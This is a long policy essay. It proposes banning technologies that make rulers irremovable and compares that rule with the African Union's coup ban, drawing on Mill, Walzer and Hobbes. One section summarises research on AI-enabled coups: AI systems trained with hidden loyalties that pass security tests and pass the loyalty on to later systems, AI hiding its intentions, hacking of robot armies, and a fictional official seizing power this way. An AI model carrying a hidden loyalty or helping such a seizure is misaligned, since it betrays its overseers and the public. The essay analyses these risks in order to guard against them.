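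In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Critics argued that this broke the EU's AI Act. Tens of thousands of people still marched in June, when they faced a fine at worst. Being identified deters people only as much as the punishment that follows, so a ban on surveillance matters most where the punishment is severe.

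A ban designed to keep rulers removable might read:

> No government may combine records of people's contacts and movements into a system that could trace most of the population, or hire others to do so. It may search such records for no more than one person in a thousand each year. Separate agencies must hold the different kinds of record, and no one person may command all of these agencies. No agency under the ruler's sole control may monitor the soldiers, officials and politicians who could help remove him.

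The rule includes a clause on hiring others because the Chinese Communist Party already pays companies to monitor public opinion online and spot trouble early, according to the Journal of Democracy's *Subject: Surveillance* (2026). The limit of one in a thousand is a judgment call. In a country of 50 million people, it would allow searches on 50,000, enough to investigate a great many crimes but also to watch every general and politician, so insiders need separate protection. Governments have good reasons to look for foreign spies in their armies, and the ban would let them do this through an agency that answers to several leaders.

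The ban doesn't require independent courts, which a military junta may not have. Dictators often keep several rival security agencies anyway, so that none of them becomes too powerful, and the ban would stop a ruler from using AI to merge their files under his own control. But it would also limit legitimate police work. After a bombing, police may want to check every phone that was near the scene, and in a city centre one such search could use up much of the year's allowance. The ban would also be harder to verify than the ban on automated forces, because merging databases takes much less time than building a robot army and leaves much less for an inspector to see.

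### Rulers who do not age

An ageless ruler could still lose an election or fall to a coup, so agelessness alone does not prevent removal. It matters once other mechanisms have closed those paths, because death would then be the only way for the ruler to leave. Banning treatments for ageing would deprive everyone else of them, and the other bans address the problem more directly.

An AI copy of the ruler is more troublesome. If the copy takes over automatically when he dies, killing him no longer ends his rule. But few dictators lose power through assassination. In the earlier example of a dictator with a 6 percent annual risk, eliminating the risk of assassination would raise median survival only from about 11 years to about 12. A copy that inherits the office still needs people to obey it, just as Kim Jong Il's officials had to accept his son. MacAskill's imagined Stalin would be irremovable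 even if he aged, because his copies fill every post that matters.

### An administration that obeys one person

Coup leaders and election winners both need officials to follow their instructions. When the Soviet leadership replaced Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev, the ministries began to take orders from Brezhnev. Suppose AI systems ran the tax office, the payroll, the telephone network and the electoral register, and accepted commands only from the ruler. Rebels could occupy every ministry and still be unable to pay their soldiers. A president who had lost an election could stop the electoral commission from announcing the result.

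Of these further candidates, this one comes closest to closing a path to removal by itself, since an election can't remove a ruler who controls the count and everything that follows it. A coup would be harder but still possible, because human soldiers might storm the data centres and force engineers to restore access. The danger comes from exclusive control, which a government could avoid even if it automated its whole civil service. A ban could require that several institutions hold the means of transferring command, and that the systems obey a successor whom those institutions recognise.

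### Income without workers

Rulers have usually needed people to work and pay taxes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but catastrophic future in which AI and robots end this dependence. A country's production and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population, so its elites would have less reason to pay for public education or to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

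Oil states offer a partial test of how an automated economy would affect removal, because oil can fund a government with few workers and little taxation. The Gulf monarchies have lasted well, but Gaddafi had oil too, and he fell to an uprising. Income without workers removes the threat of a general strike or a tax revolt, but a ruler's own soldiers can still overthrow him, so it doesn't completely block any path to removal. It mainly strengthens other barriers, since a strike may be the public's last means of pressure against a ruler with an automated army. Xu (2020) describes a similar link with surveillance, which lets a government replace expensive benefits for everyone with repression aimed at a few. No workable rule could forbid a country to automate its economy, so the list would have to protect removal in other ways.

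### People who no longer want a change

A UK government study found that AI models were already more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. But those chats were unlike life under a dictator who controls every source of information. Participants could presumably hear other opinions elsewhere, and persuading someone in a conversation is different from making them loyal to a ruler. A dictator's chatbot might have a larger effect because nobody could contradict it, or a smaller one because everyone knew he controlled it. The opposition could also benefit if it had its own chatbot.

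A ruler might be backed by persuasion so effective that hardly anyone wants him to go. If an attempt to remove him could still succeed, he is as removable as a popular elected government. The rule is right to treat him that way as long as his opponents can argue their case, because people who were talked into supporting him can be talked out of it. But if he controls every AI assistant and blocks all rivals, his opponents can't recruit anyone, and an attempt to remove him will almost certainly fail. The rule should therefore allow persuasion but forbid a monopoly on it.

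Some methods could make people impossible to persuade. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill imagines an extremist who proves his loyalty by using future technology to make his preference for his political party irrevocable. An army could require this for promotion. Its officers would still be human and formally free to refuse any order, but none ever would. The earlier case for a separate ban on designing loyal citizens applies equally to officers who alter themselves under pressure.

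### Whether the list can be complete

Apart from automated forces and total surveillance, few of these mechanisms close a removal path by themselves, but together they could close every path. Suppose an attempt at removal succeeds only if the organisers avoid arrest, enough people join them, the securityforces stand aside, and officials obey the new leaders. If each step has a 60 percent chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds about 13 percent of the time. If four tools each halve the chance of a different step, that falls to 0.8 percent, below the rule's threshold of 1 percent, although any one of the tools alone would have left it above 6 percent.

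A short list of banned mechanisms therefore can't be complete, even if it includes every technology that is dangerous by itself. It also can't include technologies that nobody has invented yet. The wording proposed earlier should apply to "a mechanism, or a combination of mechanisms", that leaves a determined attempt with less than a 1 percent chance of success.

The drawback is that the same tool would then be legal in one country and illegal in another, depending on what each already had. Governments may find this unfair, but competition law works similarly, since a merger that is harmless between two small firms may be illegal between two large ones. More seriously, somebody has to estimate the combined effect, and multiplying four uncertain estimates produces a very uncertain one. In the example, if the true chance at each step were 35 percent instead of 30, the attempt would succeed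 1.5 percent of the time and the country would comply.

A list can be less precise if it protects one removal path thoroughly. Removal by soldiers is the best candidate, because they can act without a mass movement and already have weapons. The list would have to ban automated forces, so that the ruler still needs soldiers; total surveillance, so that they can talk without him listening; engineered loyalty, so that they can change their minds; and exclusive control of the administration, so that it would obey whoever replaced him. It would have to protect ordinary soldiers as well as generals, since the generals may belong to the ruling group. Even then, the public might have no way to remove the ruler unless the army agreed.

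## Is the rule narrower than a ban on coups?

The removability rule is narrower than a coup ban in that it permits every coup whose leaders somebody could later overthrow, but broader in that it forbids some things a coup ban permits, such as a lawful purchase of police robots. The table sorts four cases by whether anyone seized power illegally or by force, and by whether people could still remove the rulers afterwards.

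| | Rulers still removable | Rulers no longer removable |
|---|---|---|
| **Coup** | Burkina Faso, January 2022: officers overthrew the elected president, and other officers overthrew them eight months later. Only the coup ban forbids this. | Hypothetical: a president hacks his own army's robots, uses them to impose martial law and disbands the legislature. Both rules forbid this. |
| **No coup** | Mexico, 2000: the PRI lost the presidential election and left office. Neither rule forbids this. | Hypothetical: an elected president, with the legislature's consent, replaces the police with machines that obey only him. Only the removability rule forbids this. |

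Neither rule is narrower than the other, because each forbids a case that the other permits. Both cases with irremovable rulers are hypothetical, since no government has yet had the machines they require. The case of the hacked army comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a few people could use AI to seize a country.

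"Narrower" can also mean that a rule forbids fewer acts, requires fewer judgments or needs less intrusion into other countries. The African Union (AU) has banned coups for more than twenty years, and its record helps to compare the two rules in each of these senses.

### The African Union's ban

For decades the AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, treated the way a government came to power as that country's own business. When 15 West African states founded the regional bloc ECOWAS in 1975, soldiers ruled seven of them. *A ruler's shield?* (Odinkalu, 2025) describes how this attitude changed after the Cold War. In 2000, African leaders meeting in Lomé agreed to condemn the removal of elected governments by coups, mercenaries or rebels, and the refusal of governments to leave office after losing an election. A committee had also proposed condemning rigged elections and constitutional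 changes designed to keep a government in power, but the leaders left these out.

The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, in force since 2012, bans not only coups but also any change to the constitution that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". If diplomacy fails, the AU must suspend the country. The people responsible may not stand in the elections held to restore democracy, and they may face trial or economic sanctions.

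As written, the rule covers some lawful extensions of power, which an ordinary coup ban does not. It also protects only democratically elected governments, so a colonel who overthrew a ruling general wouldn't clearly violate it.

By early 2024 the AU had declared 14 changes of government unconstitutional since its founding in 2002, seven of them in West Africa. But it has applied the ban unevenly. After Chad's president was killed in April 2021, the army bypassed the constitutional succession, and the AU imposed no sanctions. Chad had argued that it was under attack from foreign mercenaries, but the AU suspended Burkina Faso after its January 2022 coup even though jihadists had been attacking that country for years.

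Coup leaders have also stood for election despite the charter. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi led Egypt's 2013 coup and won the presidency in May 2014. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports that Mamady Doumbouya, who took power in Guinea in 2021 and promised to hand over to civilians, became a candidate in the December 2025 election. In Guinea-Bissau, where soldiers seized power in late 2025, the new authorities have postponed elections from 6 December 2026 to 26 November 2028. Bassene's *Crise politique en Guinée-Bissau* (2026) reports that the head of the AU Commission objected and asked them to reconsider.

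Incumbents who extend their power have met less resistance. Leaders in 18 African states removed or altered term limits 24 times between 2002 and 2020, while the continent had 21 successful coups in roughly the same period. Odinkalu argues that the AU has protected incumbents with little concern for how they stay in power, and cites another scholar who calls it "a club of incumbents". Wiebusch and Murray (2019), in *Presidential Term Limits and the African Union*, call manipulating term limits an undemocratic change of the constitution and want the AU to monitor such changes more actively.

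Courts have been slow to help. In 2015 Burundi's constitutional court allowed President Pierre Nkurunziza a third term. A regional appeal court ruled in November 2021 that this decision had violated the East African Community's treaty, but Nkurunziza had died the year before.

The removability rule would have permitted all 24 changes to term limits, because the presidents still depended on human soldiers and police. The rule is therefore narrower than the AU's charter on this point, even though the charter's clause on constitutional changes is the one closest to the rule's purpose of preventing entrenchment.

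### How many coups the rule would permit

*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) reports 491 coup attempts between 1950 and 2024, 245 of them successful. The figures come from the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition, lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026. The removability rule would have permitted practically all of these coups, because the new rulers still needed soldiers who could overthrow them.

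The harm from permitting coups depends on how long their leaders stay in power. In data from Geddes and colleagues, rulers of military regimes lost power at a rate of 16 to 20 percent a year. If coup leaders fell at that rate, half would be gone within about three or four years, and they would last five or six years on average. With about 3.3 successful coups a year since 1950, 16 to 20 coup-installed rulers would have been in power at any time. A new regime would last somewhat longer than its first ruler, because one officer can replace another without ending the regime. At the 13 percent annual breakdown rate for military regimes, the median regime would last five years.

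These are rough estimates, since some coup leaders establish personal dictatorships that last much longer. The seven soldiers who ruled founding members of ECOWAS in 1975 held power for 6 to 38 years, with a median of about 15. But a list of rulers in power on a particular date favours those who last, because a man who rules for 20 years is twenty times as likely to be on it as a man who rules for one. Five of the seven later lost power through a coup or an election. The other two, Seyni Kountché of Niger and Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo, died in office.

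Rulers who extend their own terms may pose a greater danger of entrenchment than those who take power in coups. Zhu counts 110 attempts since 1945 by leaders to stay in office when they should have handed over power. Of these, 79 percent (87) succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups. These leaders also tended to last longer than coup leaders. Part of the difference probably reflects how strong they already were, since a weak president is unlikely to try to stay past his term. A coup ban would cover the illegal extensions but not the lawful ones. This is a large omission, because Djuve and colleagues found that coups and changes guided by the incumbent were the two most common ways regimes had ended since 1789.

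The removability rule would restrict coup plotters less than a coup ban would, but governments more, because it would limit police equipment, software and databases in every country, including those where nobody has ever attempted a coup. Judging by past events, it forbids far fewer acts than a coup ban. Coup attempts have averaged between six and seven a year worldwide. If automated policing becomes cheap, governments may want to buy forbidden equipment much more often than that, and the rule would then forbid more acts than a coup ban.

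### Judgments and intrusion

A coup ban may be harder to apply than it seems, even though everyone can see tanks outside the presidential palace. As Odinkalu recounts, the political scientist Claude Welch called a coup a "clear event, easy to date", but Powell and Thyne thought this too optimistic.

The AU has had particular difficulty with popular uprisings. Widespread protests have led to the fall of at least seven African governments since 2011. In 2014, an AU panel on Egypt suggested that an uprising might be acceptable if the government had become totally authoritarian, no constitutional means of changing it worked, people from all walks of life took part, the protests were peaceful, and the army did not help to remove the government. Odinkalu asks whether an army that merely declined to act against protesters would count as involved. A strict reading of the panel's last condition could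 condemn many successful uprisings, such as Romania's in 1989, where the army's refusal to keep shooting decided the outcome.

The condition about constitutional means requires the AU to decide whether people could lawfully have removed their government. This is a limited form of the removability test, so enforcing a coup ban with an exception for justified uprisings still requires some judgment about removability.

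The removability rule requires such a judgment in every case, and usually a harder one, because nobody has yet tried to remove the ruler. Inspectors can check some of the facts, such as whether police robots stop when their operators stay at home, but they would still have to judge how the machines, the surveillance and the administration work together. A coup ban therefore requires fewer difficult judgments.

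Enforcing a coup ban requires little intrusion until someone attempts a coup, but may then require force at short notice. In December 2025, an attempt in Benin failed after regional security forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, according to ADF Magazine. The removability rule would require fewer armed interventions but far more inspections, including of police computers in peaceful countries. Many governments would find these inspections harder to accept than a promise of help against mutinous soldiers.

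For now, the removability rule is more intrusive than a ban on coups. AI-enabled coups would reduce the difference, because preventing them also requires inspections. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to search AI models for hidden loyalties, with access to the models' internal workings, their training data and ideally the code used to train them.

### Whether a coup ban entrenches rulers

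If insiders are the people most likely to remove a dictator, stopping them helps dictators stay in power. In the earlier example of a dictator with a 6 percent annual risk of removal, preventing removal by insiders tripled his median time in power to about 35 years. A perfectly enforced coup ban would have nearly the same effect, though it might permit a few insider removals, such as the vote against Khrushchev.

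The ban would do even more for a dictator who allowed no elections and could suppress unarmed protest. If the enforcer stopped every armed revolt as well as every coup, his citizens might have no way left to remove him. By preventing coups, the enforcer would become the kind of mechanism the removability rule forbids.

Events in Niger show both the value and the danger of a coup ban. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja dissolved a court that opposed him and held a referendum to prolong his rule. Soldiers overthrew him in 2010, and elections followed a year later. In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew an elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, who has been in detention since. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought Tchiani's forces for several hours in the capital, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

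Niger's junta defeated the mutiny with the help of Russian paramilitaries. New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026) reports that the head of the AU Commission condemned "any attempt to seize power by force". The AU had suspended Niger over Tchiani's own coup, and it repeated its call for constitutional government. But the condemnation favoured Tchiani, even though the charter's clause on coups protects only elected governments.

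An enforcer that stopped every illegal seizure of power would have protected Bazoum in 2023. It would also have stopped Tandja's self-coup, so soldiers would not have had that reason to remove him. An enforcer that acted only against soldiers would have protected Tandja after his self-coup. The argument that coup bans entrench rulers is therefore strongest against bans that tolerate self-coups and against any ban applied to rulers who were already dictators when the ban began.

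Defenders of a coup ban can reply that coups kill people. The leaders of Sudan's army and its main paramilitary force seized power together in 2021, then went to war with each other in April 2023. The war has killed tens of thousands of people and driven millions from their homes. Most coups do much less damage, but nobody can be sure beforehand which ones will lead to war.

Coups also tend to recur. Burkina Faso has had eight successful coups in nine attempts, and Mali had three between 2012 and 2021. According to the figures in *Coups and regimes*, 11 countries account for 154 of the world's 491 attempts since 1950, or nearly a third. Poverty and weak institutions may partly explain this, since they can cause repeated coups without one leading to the next. But a successful coup can also encourage imitation, and instability is itself harmful. Odinkalu quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu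 and James Robinson on Mexico, which had 52 presidents between 1824 and 1867. They argue that the turmoil made property insecure and left the state barely able to raise taxes.

Finally, coups often replace one autocrat with another, as do more than half of all autocratic breakdowns. allAfrica's *Military Coups Promise Change* (2026) points out that coup plotters often justify themselves by accusing the government of mismanaging the economy, though a coup may not be the best remedy for that.

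These are good reasons to discourage coups, but they don't show that coups are as bad as permanent rule. Odinkalu cites the anarchist philosopher William Godwin, who wrote in 1793 that "Anarchy is a short-lived mischief, while despotism is all but immortal". A ruling group with an annual removal rate of 0.1 percent would last a thousand years on average, which is as long as 160 to 200 successive coup leaders would last in total. This comparison leaves out the deaths and disorder that coups cause, and it matters only if such entrenchment is a real possibility. If it is, preventing even one case could be worth tolerating many short-lived juntas.

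A policy can discourage coups without making rulers irremovable. Sanctions imposed after a coup mainly reduce the number of attempts, because officers expect less benefit from winning. If sanctions deterred half of all insider removals, the dictator's annual risk would fall from 6 percent to about 4 percent, and his median survival would rise from 11 years to about 17. This would entrench him somewhat, but would hardly change a determined attempt's chance of success. Foreign troops who stop a coup reduce that chance directly. The removability rule is therefore compatible with the African Union's suspensions and sanctions, but not with an enforcer that defeats every attempt to overthrow a dictator.

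### Coups that entrench at once

A coup carried out with AI is the hardest case for the removability rule. After a conventional coup, outsiders can wait to see whether the new rulers try to entrench themselves. But if the coup leader already commands an army of loyal machines, he may be impossible to remove even on his first day in office.

The first of the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify is that AI systems that replace soldiers and officials are openly loyal to the head of an institution. Suppose a government buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a foreign power, and their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state can then order the robots to help him seize power, and some may obey. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so he may not need the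 whole army.

The second risk factor is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until the army bought robots that had it. These robots might pass every security test and obey their officers for years before he told them to stop. Davidson and colleagues note that developers can already train AI systems to hide their intentions. In April 2025, they thought this deception was still easy to detect but expected it to become harder.

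The third is exclusive access to powerful AI. A few executives or officials might control systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They could hack an army's robots, especially if most of them shared a software flaw. Or they could secretly build a private force in automated factories, where no human workers could report them. AI advisers could also help a president win elections, find legal loopholes and weaken his opponents until nobody could stop him from dissolving the legislature.

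The three risks reinforce one another. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, Nathan Reeves runs the US government's AI project and gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including those in the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't override the order, and he declares himself head of state.

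Intervention works only if it arrives before entrenchment. Let *w* be the time between a coup and the moment when its leader becomes irremovable, and *d* the time outsiders need to notice the coup, agree what to do and act. They can reverse the coup only if

*d* < *w*.

Past coup leaders never became irremovable in this sense, so *w* had no limit, but for Reeves it is zero. A coup ban enforced only after a coup would fail here, as would a removability rule enforced only after entrenchment. Even the seven days that Powell and Thyne require before counting a coup as successful would be far too long to wait.

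One advantage of the removability rule is that it forbids mechanisms before anyone uses them. If enforced, the proposed ban on automated forces would have prevented the army from acquiring robots that could defeat a national uprising without their operators' help. A coup ban that didn't cover preparations would have given an enforcer no reason to act until Reeves sent the robots to the White House.

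The proposed ban has three gaps. It applies only to governments, so a company could build a private army. It applies only to machines that could defeat a national uprising or an army revolt, though a much smaller force might seize the capital and then build a larger one. It also relies on operators being able to withhold consent, but machines with a secret loyalty might only appear to need that consent.

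Not every AI-enabled coup would entrench its leader immediately. Someone might seize power with the help of human supporters and then replace them with machines over several years. Human soldiers could still overthrow him during those years, so an enforcer that knew what to look for would have time to prevent the replacement.

### A combined rule

Another option is to ban a coup only if the people behind it use a forbidden mechanism, either to seize power or afterward. This would permit conventional coups such as Burkina Faso's, but prohibit Reeves's coup and a general's gradual replacement of his troops after taking power.

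This rule would be too weak to replace the other two. It would forbid fewer acts than either of them, and it wouldn't cover an elected president who lawfully automated his police. It would also be hard to apply to a coup whose leaders might later build a forbidden mechanism, because nobody can know on the day of the coup what they will build.

As an addition to the removability rule, it would be more useful. A coup is a visible event that would tell an enforcer where to look. New juntas also have an unusually strong reason to automate their forces, since their leaders face perhaps a one in five chance of losing power in any year. An enforcer could leave a junta in place while preventing it from making itself permanent. The addition could take this form:

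> Nobody may seize power, or illegally extend it, with machines that use force without relying on people who could refuse. No government, company or private person may build AI systems with hidden loyalties, and no one person may command enough automated weapons to seize a capital. Anyone who takes power by force must open the country's armed forces and security databases to inspection within a month. For five years, the new rulers may not acquire more automated weapons or merge surveillance records.

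The limit on any one person's command closely follows a recommendation by Davidson and colleagues, who also suggest requiring several senior officials to approve orders, possibly with a judicial veto. The five-year period is a judgment call, chosen because it is close to the estimated average time coup leaders stay in power. It would give other people time to challenge a junta before it could acquire a machine army, though it would not guarantee that the junta fell.

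Davidson and colleagues also propose that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. In a democracy, this would be a valuable protection against someone like Reeves. But their recommendations are mainly for democracies, and a law-abiding machine army would be dangerous elsewhere. If the law required obedience to a hereditary dictator, the machines would defend him against every coup. Even in a democracy, they might keep obeying a president who had lawfully given himself permanent control. Training machines to obey the law enforces a ban on coups, so it can't replace the requirement that force depend on people who could refuse.

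A hidden loyalty that no auditor can find would defeat both the combined rule and a coup ban. Using AI from several independent companies would reduce this risk, since one compromised supplier would control only part of the army. This would help less if the companies trained their systems with the same tools or copied one another's models.

Juntas would also object to the five-year restriction, especially in countries such as Niger and Burkina Faso that are fighting jihadists, and could reasonably argue that armed drones save soldiers' lives. The rule could allow drones that human pilots control one at a time, because pilots could still refuse to fire on a crowd or on their fellow soldiers. A junta would then need thousands of pilots to fly thousands of drones.

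## Is the rule neutral between political systems?

The removability rule would need the agreement of governments that disagree about how to govern. A king or a party secretary might accept a limit on his power, but probably not if he thought it was a way of imposing another country's system on him. Whether the rule would impose such a system depends on what "neutral" means.

Political philosophers usually ask whether a state is neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. They distinguish three kinds of neutrality, which also apply to a rule about regimes. A rule is neutral in justification if the reasons for it don't assume that one system of government is best. It is neutral in aim if its purpose is not to promote a particular system. It is neutral in effect if every system is as likely to survive with the rule as without it.

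A rule can be neutral in its aim but not in its effects. A state may stop punishing heresy to end a civil war, without judging which church is right or wanting any of them to grow. But a church that kept its members by force will then shrink. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), gave up on neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any constitution helps some ways of life win followers and hinders others.

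### Comparing the two rules

Both the removability rule and a coup ban can be neutral in aim. A general coup ban protects monarchies and republics alike, but the African Union's version isn't neutral because it protects only elected governments. Some supporters of the removability rule may hope it leads to more democracies, but a monarchist who feared a permanent republic could support it too.

A coup ban is fairly neutral between political systems but favours incumbents over challengers. The usual justification for it is that political violence is harmful, and almost every government believes this about its own overthrow. However, the ban also rests on the assumption that existing law deserves protection whatever it contains, so it protects whoever holds office when it takes effect. In Egypt, a ban starting in June 2013 would have protected Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, while one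 starting in August would have protected the government that the army installed after overthrowing him.

The removability rule favours no officeholder. It is justified on the grounds that any ruler may turn out badly, and nobody can correct the mistake if the ruler cannot be removed. This is a claim about human error rather than an ideal of government, though it contradicts some political doctrines.

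The rule is not neutral in effect, because it disadvantages repressive regimes the most. By the earlier estimate, machines that protected a dictator from both insiders and the public would add about 86 years to his median time in power, which the rule would prevent. An elected government whose voters can dismiss it would give up some cheap policing but little time in office.

These differences could change how many countries are democracies. Let *v* be the annual probability that an autocracy becomes a democracy, and *u* the probability that a democracy becomes an autocracy. If both stay constant, the long-run share of countries that are democracies is

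*v* / (*u* + *v*).

About 4.9 percent of autocratic regimes have broken down each year, and somewhat fewer than half of those breakdowns led to democracy, so *v*, the yearly rate at which autocracies become democracies, has been about 2.2 percent. If *u*, the rate at which democracies become autocracies, were 1.5 percent, about 59 percent of countries would be democracies in the long run. If automated forces cut *v* to 0.3 percent, that share would fall to about 17 percent. The removability rule would help democracy by preventing that fall, although that is not its purpose. A coup ban would leave the share unchanged if it cut both rates in the same proportion, but it would probably help democracy too, since coups seem to have caused a larger share of democratic breakdowns than of autocratic ones.

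A rule can affect some parties more than others without being unfair, just as a law against theft restricts thieves more than anyone else. But a government deciding whether to sign a treaty will care more about what it could lose than about whether the reasons for the rule are neutral.

### Why opponents of intervention might support it

Even people who oppose foreign intervention have a reason, on their own premises, to support a rule that outsiders impose on governments. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a free country generally should not help another people overthrow its own rulers. He thought the only good test of whether a people was ready for free institutions was whether enough of them would risk hardship and danger to win their freedom. If a foreign army won it for them, they wouldn't have learned to defend it, and a general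 or a group of conspirators would soon take it away.

Mill made an exception for peoples under foreign rule and for those whose own tyrant relied on foreign arms. In 1849 Russia helped Austria crush a Hungarian revolt that had seemed likely to succeed. Mill thought Britain should have warned Russia that it would help Hungary if Russia helped Austria, because British help would only have restored a balance that Russia was upsetting. He applied these principles only to "civilized" nations and held that "barbarians" had no rights as nations. A modern version of his argument has to drop that distinction.

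A loyal machine army would make Mill's test of a people's fitness for freedom useless. Mill wrote that a people stays free because it is determined to, and because nobody inside the country "could compel it to be otherwise". He therefore assumed that domestic rulers couldn't subdue a sufficiently determined people. If machines could subdue any population, a failed revolt would not show whether the rebels were fit for freedom.

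A strict reader could object that Mill expected a free people to withstand "any force which can be mustered within the country", even by those who control public revenue, and that this might include robots bought with taxes. But in 1859 a ruler who spent money on force had to hire people, and the countrymen he hired could change sides. A ruler who depended on a foreign company to supply and maintain his robots would also resemble Mill's tyrant who relied on foreign arms.

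The political theorist Michael Walzer drew on Mill's essay in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*. Beaumont, in *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence*, says Walzer used the essay very selectively because he was interested mainly in the passages about intervening to protect third parties. In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) defended the book against four critics who thought it protected tyrannies. He replied that citizens may judge their government illegitimate and rebel, but that foreigners must normally presume some "fit" between a government and its community because they know too little about the community's history and loyalties. He allowed exceptions when a nation within a state is fighting for independence, when another power has already intervened in a civil war, and when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of people.

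Walzer used Nicaragua to show how foreign intervention can stop a country's own political groups from bargaining over their next government. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they broadened their alliance, and their new partners made them commit to a particular kind of regime. A foreign army that rescued them in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short and chosen the new government itself.

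One of Walzer's critics, Gerald Doppelt, objected that a civil war might show only which side had more force. Walzer answered that soldiers and police officers "come from families, villages, neighborhoods, classes", and won't fight for long unless the regime has some social support. So if a government holds out against rebels for years, some of its people must support it. This inference would fail with automated forces, because robots would fight just as long for a ruler everyone hated.

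Walzer also argued that foreigners can never identify a point at which self-determination has clearly failed, because revolutions often come unexpectedly, as in Iran under the Shah. Automation could create such a point, when the ruler's forces stop depending on anyone who could refuse. Inspectors could look for it without judging how popular the government was or whether its traditions were good.

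The argument also doesn't appeal to democracy. Walzer imagined an Algeria whose revolutionaries promise a secular democracy but create a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into social democrats without their feeling any loss. Walzer was certain that Sweden shouldn't put it in Algeria's water, because the Algerians' religion and politics have value for them and their own political struggles have value too. An Algerian dictator who used a similar chemical to make everyone loyal might leave their religion intact, but he would end their political struggles.

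Whether Walzer's argument supports the removability rule depends on whether it rests mainly on the "fit" between a state and its community or on the community's ability to change its mind later. Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, points out that Walzer uses "fit" ambiguously, sometimes as a standard of legitimacy and sometimes as a fact that may hold even when a state is objectively illegitimate. A traditional kingdom that automated its army with wide public approval might fit its community very well, so the case against automating the army has to rest on the community's ability to change its mind.

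Support for non-intervention isn't confined to one political camp. Walzer (2007), in *Mill's “A few words on non-intervention”*, recalls that the antiwar movement liked Mill's essay, though many leftists would probably have supported an invasion to end apartheid. The right wanted to roll back Soviet tyranny in Europe. A justification that begins from non-intervention therefore has a good claim to be neutral.

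The case for the rule doesn't justify every way of enforcing it. In his 1980 reply, Walzer opposed letting outsiders determine a country's constitution, but he didn't rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure. Someone who agreed with him could support a treaty against machine armies but oppose going to war to enforce it.

### Whether states could already crush their peoples

Some of Walzer's critics thought that peoples had lost the power to free themselves long before AI. Walzer quotes Richard Wasserstrom, who in a 1978 review called it "surprisingly unrealistic" to suppose that a modern state needs its citizens' genuine consent to control them. If Wasserstrom was right, Mill's test was already useless and machine armies would change little.

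David Luban attacks the idea of a union between people and government. Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, quotes his description of a typical medium-sized dictatorship, which each year carries out a few score executions and a few hundred tortures, imprisons a few thousand people for political reasons, and keeps a few million others cautious. Luban asks why the jails are so full if the government fits its people. He also sees no reason to presume that foreigners are ignorant, since they can consult scholars, expatriates and spies. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, he calls the unified nation-state a myth that hides class conflict and repression. He would permit outsiders to use force to protect people's basic rights to security and subsistence if the expected benefits justified the harm.

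Events soon went against Wasserstrom, whose review appeared in December 1978. The Shah fell two months later, and Somoza fell the following July. Most of the autocracies that Geddes and colleagues counted had also ended by 2010, but military coups ended more of them than popular uprisings and rebels did. Such a coup doesn't show that a people can free itself in Mill's sense. Mill's argument therefore supports keeping mass uprisings possible, and a rule that protected only the army's power to remove the ruler would not satisfy it.

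Luban could accept all this and reply that people being tortured can't wait for the regime to fall. Historical evidence can't refute this objection, because his complaint is that non-intervention protects the wrong thing, and he could say the same of the removability rule.

### Hobbes and the undivided sovereign

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England, that subjects may never lawfully depose their sovereign. In his account, people make a covenant with one another to obey a sovereign, who makes no covenant with them and so can't break one. If subjects could decide that the sovereign had forfeited power, nobody would have authority to settle their disagreements about it. They would have to fight, and they had set up a sovereign to escape that kind of fighting.

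The removability rule gives nobody a legal right to depose anyone, so Hobbes's sovereign could comply with it while treating every rebellion as a crime. Walzer made a related distinction when critics accused him of a Hobbesian theory of legitimacy. He accepted that foreigners should respect the sovereignty of a stable Hobbesian state, but he didn't recommend Hobbes's argument to its subjects.

The disagreement also extends beyond law. Hobbes thought that no state could last forever, but that people who reasoned well could keep one from collapsing from within. He might have welcomed an army that could never mutiny, and he would probably have seen the removability rule as a way of keeping civil war possible.

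The best reply to Hobbes uses his own account of why subjects can trust an absolute ruler. He held that a monarch's riches, power and honour arise only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects, so a monarch who ruined them would ruin himself. A ruler with machine soldiers and an automated economy wouldn't need strong or prosperous subjects, so Hobbes's reassurance would no longer apply. Hobbes also allowed subjects to resist anyone who came to kill them, even the sovereign, but that liberty would be of little use against an army that nobody could resist.

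Hobbes's fear of anarchy is still a serious objection in countries where the fall of a government might leave none in its place. But more than half of the regime endings in the Geddes data involved no deaths, so removing an autocracy does not usually lead to a state of war. A Hobbesian has to argue that the risk of civil war is worse than the risk of a permanent ruler who no longer needs his subjects alive.

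### Mandates from God, history or a party

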